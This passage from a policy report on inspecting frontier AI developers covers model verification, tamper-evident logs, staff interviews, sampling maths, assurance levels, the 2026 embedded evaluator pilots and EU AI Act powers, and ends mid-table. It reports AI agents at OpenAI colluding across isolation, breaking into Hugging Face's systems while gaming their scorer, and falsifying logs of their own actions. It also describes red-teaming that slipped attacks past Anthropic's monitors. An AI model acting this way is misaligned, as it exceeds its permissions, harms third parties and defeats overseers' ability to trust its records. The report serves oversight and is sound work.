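The inspectors also have to confirm that the model they test is the one in use, because the company could show them a special version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. They could compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single number in the model weights would change the hash, so matching hashes show that two sets of weights are identical. However, the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or safety filters. The inspectors could also send the same prompts to the test copy and to the system in daily use, and compare the answers. Brundage and colleagues propose a statistical comparison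 of this kind. It needs many prompts because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the inspectors should choose the prompts on the day of the inspection.

Live tests can set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' activity so that the company can filter out the resulting alarms. But staff who see the label will know it is a test, so if the inspectors want to see how staff react, only one or two trusted people at the company should be able to recognise the label.

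How disruptive an inspection is depends on what the inspectors examine. According to Gomez and colleagues, testing a model's abilities can directly delay its release, but checks of logging, access controls and monitoring usually don't. Inspectors could focus surprise visits on these checks and schedule long tests of a new model for a date that suits both sides.

Inspectors who visit a developer's office won't see computers it keeps elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections to look for undeclared computing clusters, and simple sanity checks, such as questioning a large AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses. A developer can't alter these records, though they don't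 cover its own data centres.

### Reading documents and logs

Documents show what the company knew and how it reached its decisions. An inspector who reads how the company tested its monitoring may find that the test used only weak attacks or skipped part of the system. Incident reports can show which systems to test and which people to interview.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might need into four kinds:

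- Structural information includes policies and organisation charts.
- Procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of systems.
- Operational information includes incident records and interviews with staff.
- Technical information includes logs, code and the results of model tests.

Companies can share their policies with inspectors at little risk, but policies only describe what should happen. Technical information allows a much better check of what a company actually does, but it is also the most damaging to leak.

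A tamper-evident log shows whether anybody has altered or deleted an entry. Each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. A company could recalculate all the later hashes to hide a change, so it should also send the latest hash to an outside body every hour. The outside body can't read the log from the hash, but an inspector can later use the hash to check that nobody has changed the earlier entries.

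This doesn't stop the company from tampering, but Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the right standard for AI governance, as it is for the IAEA, because nobody can make equipment absolutely tamper-proof. The same reasoning applies to logs, but a tamper-evident log can still contain entries that were false or incomplete from the start. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity for technical reasons.

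The inspectors should draw their own samples from the logs. To show that neither side has rigged the draw, they could use a program that picks entries based on a number nobody could have known in advance, such as that morning's lottery result.

Lawyers can also delay an inspection. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may have to find and redact personal data and irrelevant secrets before they share a document. The company could use that time to decide what else to withhold from the inspectors. Inspectors could instead read the originals on site, with lawyers screening only the copies that leave the building.

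The company may also fear that anything it shows an inspector will end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by requiring inspectors to warn the developer, where the law allows, of any legal demand for the material and to ask the court to keep it confidential. A company that fears lawsuits also has a reason to write less down, and inspectors would then depend more on interviews.

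### Interviewing technical staff without a script

Well before the first evaluators worked inside AI developers, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that a US government agency regularly interview the companies' staff. In one of the paper's scenarios, some employees worry about a dangerous new model but don't know whom to contact or when anybody would take them seriously.

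In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed that inspections include semi-structured interviews, in which the examiner prepares some topics but follows up freely on the answers. They point out that an organisation determined to hide something could stop its employees from contacting an inspectorate, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a possible solution.

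Inspectors should choose whom to interview from the staff list and the duty rota, without asking managers for suggestions. If the subject is monitoring, they could pick people who built the monitors and people who review alarms at night. They should also include engineers who use AI agents every day but don't work on safety, since these engineers may know about shortcuts that the safety team doesn't know about. Adding a few names at random makes it harder for managers to guess whom to coach.

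"Show me the last alarm you handled" is a good opening request because the inspector can see the answer on the screen. If a reviewer says she handles every alarm the day it arrives, but the log shows that two of her last ten waited four days, the inspector can ask her why. She may have been on holiday, or her manager may have told her to put other work first, and the inspector can check her explanation against the rota and her colleagues' alarms. It also helps to start from the log, for example by finding an alarm that somebody closed within eight seconds and asking that person how they decided.

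Inspectors can learn some things only by asking staff, because no log records them. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether current safety methods will still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready in time. An inspector can't verify a forecast, but if most of the safety team privately expects a method to fail before its replacement is ready, the company's leaders should have to explain their plan.

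*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is not doing banned research. Employees could sign a similar statement about safety measures, and an inspector could choose one of them and ask what they checked before signing. This would make employees more careful about signing statements they know little about.

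Employees who speak openly to inspectors need protection, which rules against leaks can weaken. Charnock and colleagues mention having lawyers review evaluators' notes before the notes leave the building. If these are the company's lawyers, the company will learn who said what. The inspectors should therefore keep interview notes separate from technical notes and leave the interview notes with an independent custodian, who could check them for trade secrets without showing them to the company. The agreement should also state that employees' confidentiality contracts don't stop them from answering an inspector. Employees could bring their own lawyer to interviews, but the company's lawyer shouldn't attend.

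Interviewees may also need protection from the inspector. For international inspections, Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. Scher also lists lie detectors as a possible tool, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Lie detectors would probably do more harm than good at an AI company, because they would make honest engineers less willing to talk.

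Rewards could encourage people to report problems between inspections. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. An AI inspectorate would need to check each tip, since large rewards can also attract weak or invented claims.

### What can each level of audit conclude?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

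| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety records, interviews across departments | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
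| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

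At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could conclude that the company ran its safety tests and followed its own rules for releasing the model. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that there were no secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to support such conclusions even if the company has great resources and is trying hard to cheat, so that rival countries could rely on them in a treaty.

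Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they described the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Short-notice and unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, partly because of what auditors assume at each level. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they have less reason to arrive by surprise. AAL-3 auditors can examine anything at any time, but they assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended. Only AAL-4 auditors have to consider that the company may have tampered with the equipment, and a sudden visit is one way to check the readings.

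Unannounced visits could be useful well before AAL-4 is achievable. AAL-4 is out of reach mainly because it needs hardware that can prove what it has computed, extremely reliable logging software and several independent teams, none of which an unannounced visit requires. Wasil, Reed and colleagues judged in 2024 that the expertise to inspect AI developers already existed, although nobody had settled which standards to apply. Most companies that game an inspection probably don't tamper with hardware but do something much simpler, such as tidying up before the inspectors arrive. Adding a few unannounced days to an AAL-2 audit would make this harder at little extra cost.

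### A two-day check of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers all activity by AI agents inside the company. Four inspectors from the vetted pool arrive unannounced, with working accounts. The developer keeps tamper-evident logs and sends their hashes to an outside body. A session here means one agent working on one task.

| Time | What the inspectors do | What this could establish | What it could not establish |
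|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:30 | Copy the monitoring settings, the list of agents and the record of recent changes | The current settings, and whether anybody has just changed them | Whether the list of agents is complete |
| 9:30 | Ask the head of monitoring what counts as an agent, as activity and as monitoring | What exactly the company is claiming | Whether the claim is true |
| 10:30 | List the past month's sessions from computing bills, login records and code changes, and compare them with the monitoring records | Whether some sessions have no monitoring record at all | Whether other sessions left no trace in any of these sources |
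| 13:00 | Two inspectors draw a random sample and check that the monitoring covered each session from start to finish | A gap, or a rough limit on how common gaps are | That there are no gaps |
| 13:00 | The other two interview eight engineers separately | Exceptions and workarounds that nobody wrote down | Anything the engineers don't know or won't say |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | Run harmless test sessions that should raise an alarm | Whether the monitoring notices these actions today | Whether it would notice an agent that hides what it is doing |
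| 11:00 | Follow 30 past alarms from detection to decision | Whether a person reviewed them, and how quickly | How many harmful actions raised no alarm |
| 13:00 | Put any contradictions to the staff concerned | Whether there is an innocent explanation that the records support | Whether an explanation without records is honest |
| 15:00 | Show the company the facts they intend to report | Mistakes in the inspectors' own work | Whether the monitoring will be as good next month |

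The question at 9:30 matters because a company could describe its monitoring as complete when most sessions get only a quick automatic scan. Charnock and colleagues explain that running the most capable monitors on everything is very expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and keep the better ones for riskier work. A percentage can be just as misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but a gap in coverage still kept it from identifying a July 2026 incident in which internal models broke into another company's systems.

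At 10:30 the inspectors must build their list of sessions from sources other than the monitoring system. If they sampled from the monitoring records, every session in the sample would have a record, so the check could not find sessions that the system had missed.

The afternoon's sample can find sessions that the monitoring covered only partly. If a share *q* of all sessions has this problem and the inspectors check *n* sessions at random, their chance of finding at least one is

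1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a problem occurs in 1% of sessions, inspectors who review a random sample of 300 have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in only 0.1%, the chance is 26%, and they would need to review about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance.

Inspectors can do better by concentrating on the most dangerous work. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve agents with access to model weights or other critical systems, and that all the gaps are in those sessions. The sessions with gaps, still 0.1% of the total, then make up 5% of this group, and checking 60 sessions from it is enough for a 95% chance of finding a gap. At one minute per session, two inspectors could check these 60 and the original 300 in three hours.

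Inspectors can't prove a claim about all activity by checking a sample, though a single gap would disprove it. If they find no gaps, they could report that gaps probably affect fewer than 1% of the sessions they listed. If they find one, they should also report how much it matters, because an unmonitored agent that can copy model weights is much more worrying than one that books meeting rooms.

Even complete monitoring would miss some harmful actions. In a METR study cited by Charnock and colleagues, monitors caught an average of 52% of them, rising to 80% when they could read the agents' reasoning. Measuring well what share a particular company's monitors catch takes tests longer than two days, and surprise matters less for those.

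### Finding enough inspectors

Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of them work for the developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from other safety work.

But narrow checks like this one don't need many people. Suppose there are six frontier developers and each gets four such visits a year. With four inspectors per visit, and eight days of preparation and writing for each inspector in addition to the two days on site, this comes to

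6 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 960 working days a year,

or about five full-time jobs. A pool of 20 people could do it in about ten weeks each, although inspectors who also have other jobs would need to disclose any ties to the developers.

Not all inspectors have to be AI researchers. Gomez and colleagues argue that the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors transfer well to checking logs, access controls and monitoring. A team of four might therefore need only one or two specialists in frontier AI. AI tools could do some of the reading. Scher describes software that would search a company's code and report only possible violations, which would help protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure nobody had manipulated the software and that the company had run it on all the code.

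The shortage is much more serious for other questions. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators would need expertise comparable to that of senior researchers in the field to judge whether today's safety methods will still work on more capable models. Inspectorates would have to compete with developers for people with that expertise.

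## What have the first inspections inside AI companies shown?

Small teams of outside evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Their visits show what skilled outsiders can find with inside access, how long it takes them and how much the companies let them publish. The visits did not test the effect of surprise, because the companies had invited the evaluators, agreed on the subject and knew the dates.

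### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which meant playing the attacker and trying to get harmful actions past them. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and had staff answer his questions. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time. Rein also left examples of disguised attacks that could help test later monitoring systems.

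Surprise would have added little to this inspection. Notice gives a company time to hide problems it knows about, but Anthropic could not hide weaknesses it had not discovered. Rein needed three weeks and people to explain the systems to him much more than he needed to arrive unannounced.

The exercise was small, with one person testing part of the monitoring once. METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tested the internal monitoring for three weeks. They also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's October summary. Two exercises are limited evidence, but because both found new weaknesses, the monitoring at other developers probably has undiscovered weaknesses too.

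### Two days that became six at OpenAI

The other pilot investigated an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research examine how the agents had behaved. The three employees planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but they returned for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

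METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the delays. After the first visit, the investigators had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. After the second, they reported that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI produced a fuller set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. Some misunderstandings lasted until the third visit. The investigators had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

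They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for ways to trick the program that scored their test. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. Inspectors therefore need logs that neither the company's staff nor its AI agents can edit.

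An open-ended inquiry easily takes longer than planned, because each answer can lead to another question and nobody knows at the start which data will be missing. OpenAI agreed to both extensions, but it could have refused. An inspectorate that plans two-day visits should keep its inspectors free for several more days and be able to extend a visit without the company's permission.

The investigation was also limited. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes, some earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The report therefore covers much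 of how the agents in the incident behaved but does not judge how well OpenAI handled it. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from those agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators employee-level access at his company, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft broadly supported the idea.

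The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter on 18 September with conditions for this work. Dozens of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main demands:

- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's internal assessors.
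- They can speak to the board and other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results.
- The company can't retaliate against them.
- Each company hosts several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The forum's members hope to do this work themselves, so they have an interest in generous terms. But the first demand would give evaluators only what resident inspectors at American nuclear plants already have by law. None of the five demands concerns surprise inspections, although an evaluator with an employee's access can open a log without warning anybody.

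OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security weakness, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a failed test, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

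### What had begun by December

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

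METR's new terms with Anthropic are better than the old ones. Under an earlier agreement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR may now tell readers that Anthropic has removed something, and whether METR's conclusions depend on the removed material.

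METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, since faster development elsewhere could increase the risks. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR, so its independence matters even more than its access.

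METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

Four organisations signed up for the pilots at OpenAI that the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table includes the METR team at Anthropic for comparison.

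| Host and evaluator | Team or time | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people, since October | At first, how much AI speeds up research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can't freely publish what employees say |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
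| OpenAI: METR | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, then monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These pilots don't yet fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this disappointed many AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but fears that OpenAI is retreating from the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The terms may improve, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six weeks with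 a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Some of the limits would matter a great deal in an inspection. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. An evaluator who has to ask for every new file also reveals where the inquiry is heading, so the company gets some notice even if the evaluator works in its offices. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

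Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against mistakes and gossip. But asking the company to confirm something that few people know may reveal who mentioned it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal.

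The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps the public from learning about internal deployment, which outsiders already know least about. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee directly. This meets the open letter's demand for access to a governing body, though the committee still has to act on what it reads.

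### Four ways to choose the moment

If evaluators aren't there permanently, somebody has to decide when they come. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four options.

| Timing | Who or what picks the moment | Main advantage | Main drawback | Nearest example so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer, in agreement with the evaluator | Easy to arrange, good for trying out new methods | The developer may never invite anyone back | METR at Anthropic in March |
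| Periodic | The calendar | Evaluators can check whether earlier problems are fixed | The developer can prepare | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a jump in capabilities or a failed safeguard | Scrutiny comes when risk has changed | Often only the developer can see the trigger | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| Unannounced | The evaluator, within an agreed period | Evaluators are more likely to see normal conditions | Hard to organise, and developers may refuse | None |

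The OpenAI investigation fits the third row only loosely, because the company had not committed beforehand to inviting anyone after an incident. An agreed trigger would have left it less choice about doing so.

Charnock and colleagues see all four as stopgaps. They argue that evaluators should be present continuously, because developers change their models, permissions and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Permanent evaluators can notice a change as it happens and test whether a repair still works a month later. They already know the systems and have working accounts, so they could also start investigating an incident at once. METR and Redwood first arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period they examined.

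A simple calculation supports the argument about gaps. Suppose a fault in the monitoring lasts two weeks and leaves no record, and inspectors come for one day in each 13-week quarter. The chance that the visit falls within the fault is

2/13 ≈ 15%,

and it is the same whether the date is fixed or random. Surprise stops a company from moving its bad weeks away from the inspection, but it doesn't make a one-day visit cover more days. An inspector who is there all the time could see the fault, though only by looking in the right place. If the fault does leave a record that nobody can edit, the quarterly visitor can find it too, and permanent presence adds much less.

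Permanent presence is also expensive. Six evaluators at each of six developers would mean 36 full-time jobs, about seven times the number needed for the quarterly two-day checks calculated earlier. Charnock and colleagues accept that permanent presence might not be worthwhile for systems that change slowly, but they expect a frontier developer to have few such systems.

### Permanent inspectors in other industries

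The American nuclear power, meat and banking industries have all used permanent on-site inspectors. Nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In all three industries, permanent inspectors have missed serious problems or failed to follow them up.

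In late 2007 an undercover investigator for an animal welfare group filmed workers at a Californian slaughterhouse forcing sick cows to stand so they would pass inspection. The company that ran the plant then recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest meat recall in American history at the time. Government inspectors had worked at the plant every day, but according to the investigator, they checked the live animals at predictable times, so the workers knew when to have the cows standing.

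In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that its inspectors had known of symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging, but had not followed them up properly. The plant's owner had also given the NRC false information. Surprise inspections would not have helped much, because the inspectors had already seen the symptoms.

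Something similar happened at Wells Fargo, whose employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. OCC examiners knew by early 2010 that the bank had received about 700 complaints from whistleblowers about its sales practices. The OCC's own review later found no sign that the examiners had investigated the cause, and the scandal didn't become public for years.

These three cases are famous failures, and nobody can count the accidents that permanent inspectors prevented. The studies of banks suggest that closer supervision does reduce risk on average. The cases show that keeping inspectors on site removes the gaps between visits, but problems can still go unnoticed or without follow-up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations at AI companies "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if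 their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

Wills would deal with this by making the inspectors public officials with the power to act. Under his proposal, companies would have to accept supervision before they could do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would begin by reading regular reports, interviewing staff and observing meetings. When they found a problem, they could start with informal advice, and in serious cases delay a release or withdraw a licence. They would also learn about new capabilities and internal uses before the public did, which invited evaluators can do only as far as the company allows.

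Wills concedes that supervisors with access to so much information could become targets for hackers. Evaluators already face this problem. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its computers for weaknesses, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Inspectors can supervise a company continuously without working in its offices. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own buildings, and AI inspectors have less reason to walk around a site than nuclear inspectors do. An inspector with a permanent account on the developer's systems could read most logs from a secure room elsewhere. Being on site is more useful for interviewing staff, overhearing what worries them, and examining material too sensitive to leave the building.

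### When inspectors side with the company

Regulatory capture happens when officials put the companies they oversee ahead of the public. They may hope for a job at one of those companies, or may adopt the outlook of the people they see every day. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong in its supervision. His 2009 report, based on interviews with Fed staff, described too much deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up. The staff had little reason to invent these problems, so the report is good evidence that they existed, but it doesn't show how much the deference contributed to the crisis.

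Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded slightly fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may have become more lenient, or the factory may have learned what they look for.

Pressure to be lenient can also come from above. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an early inspection of the part later found to be damaged, but let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced the decision, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed. Moving the resident inspectors elsewhere would not have prevented the decision, since officials at headquarters made it.

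Evaluators at AI companies are under a different pressure, because they depend on being invited back. In a footnote to its report on the OpenAI incident, METR says its investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their main conclusions. METR had spent only six days at OpenAI and had taken no payment from it, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It didn't need the money, because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. Financial independence and short visits are therefore not enough to remove the pressure while the company can refuse to have evaluators back.

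Regulators use several remedies against capture:

- Rotation, such as the NRC's seven-year limit, moves inspectors on before they get too close.
- Cooling-off periods, like the one for senior bank examiners, delay a move to the company. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also cover them, along with conflicts of interest.
- Outside review has people who don't work at the company check the findings of those who do. Charnock and colleagues suggest using the evaluation organisation's other staff for this.
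- Joint examinations look at the same subject at several companies, so that a lenient inspector stands out.

Anthropic adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Some of these remedies conflict when there are only a handful of developers. An inspector who rotated from Anthropic to OpenAI would take knowledge of one company's methods to its competitor, which cooling-off periods are supposed to prevent. An inspectorate could instead bring inspectors back to its own office for a year between postings, but it would then need more inspectors. Seven years is also too long for a posting in AI, where a developer might replace its models many times before the inspector moves on. Two years might be a reasonable compromise, since new inspectors need months to learn a company's systems.

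Outside review looks like the easiest remedy to start with, because it needs only a few people and works even if the residents don't notice that their outlook has changed.

### Surprise checks by a second team

A separate team could make this review more effective by arriving unannounced, like the engineers who rechecked the auditors' readings in the Gujarat experiment. At an AI developer, the team could re-examine a random fifth of the incidents, alarms and permissions that the residents had approved.

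Suppose the residents wrongly approve ten problems in a year. If the second team recognises every problem it re-examines, the chance that it finds at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Residents who know this have a strong reason to be careful. The company also has less to gain from befriending them.

The two teams would help each other in more ordinary ways. The developer would already have accounts, laptops and workspace set up for the residents, so a vetted visitor could begin within minutes, which solves one of the main practical problems with surprise inspections. Residents know what a normal week looks like and can say whether the monitoring settings the visitors find are the usual ones. The visitors might question something the residents have stopped noticing, such as an alarm that everybody closes without reading. A visitor arriving at the slaughterhouse between the usual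 checks might have seen the sick cows.

But residents should not know the date in advance, because they eat lunch with the people under inspection and could give it away by accident. The second team should also report to someone other than the residents' manager, who might not want to hear that the residents missed something.

A surprise team would know much less about the company than the residents do. At OpenAI, three experienced investigators took three visits to understand the data properly. A surprise team should therefore have narrow tasks, such as re-examining a sample or checking current permissions, and leave long investigations to the residents. Residents might also resent the checks as a sign of distrust. An inspectorate could reduce this resentment by checking every resident equally often and publishing how often the surprise team agreed with the residents.

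## Who could order a surprise inspection of an AI developer?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. In December 2026, no government clearly had the power to arrive unannounced at a frontier developer in the United States and examine how it trains, guards and uses its models. The European Union came closest, since its officials could enter a company's European offices without warning, but they could check only products such as chatbots, not the models behind them.

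### What the EU can demand from model makers

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The European Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office, and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three articles contain the main powers:

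- Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act obliges model makers to write, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the text.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't enough or if it wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole.
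- Article 93 lets the Commission request corrections, and even ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.

A company that refuses an information request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of the three articles mentions entering a building or interviewing staff, and they also make surprise difficult. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. Its request for access must then state the purpose, reasons and deadline, so the company learns what the evaluators are looking for before giving them access.

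*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that the access may include the model weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the company's employees have. This is more access than OpenAI has given Transluce. The company must also remove any technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

The Commission can order the company to stop logging what the evaluators do, so that managers can't use the logs to warn the team being examined. But if a secret later leaks, the company will find it harder to show whether an evaluator took it. An independent body could keep the log instead.

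Companies can object to an expert the Commission appoints, but they have no veto like the one Iran used against nuclear inspectors. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. It can also keep a standing list of experts, which would save time after an incident.

The implementing rules set no minimum deadline for giving access. The Commission could therefore try to demand it within hours, although a company might challenge such a deadline as unreasonable. It would also work only if the accounts already existed. The Commission could then inspect a model at short notice, but it would have no right to question engineers on site.

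### The EU's unannounced visits

Inspectors of ordinary products have had broader powers for years. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) allows the national authorities that check toys, machines and other goods to make unannounced on-site inspections. They may also enter premises a company uses for its business to find violations and obtain evidence.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave these powers to the AI Office for certain AI products. The powers began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. They mainly cover products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines.

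Under the final text, published by the Council of the EU, officials may enter the company's premises, examine and copy its data, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection, but the text doesn't require it to warn the company. Officials explain the subject and purpose when they conduct the inspection. They must notify a company when they open a formal investigation, but they can use their inspection powers before opening one. Some countries require a judge's permission to enter, which the AI Office can get in advance. The judge checks that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

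| | Model rules | Rules for products built on a company's own model |
|---|---|---|
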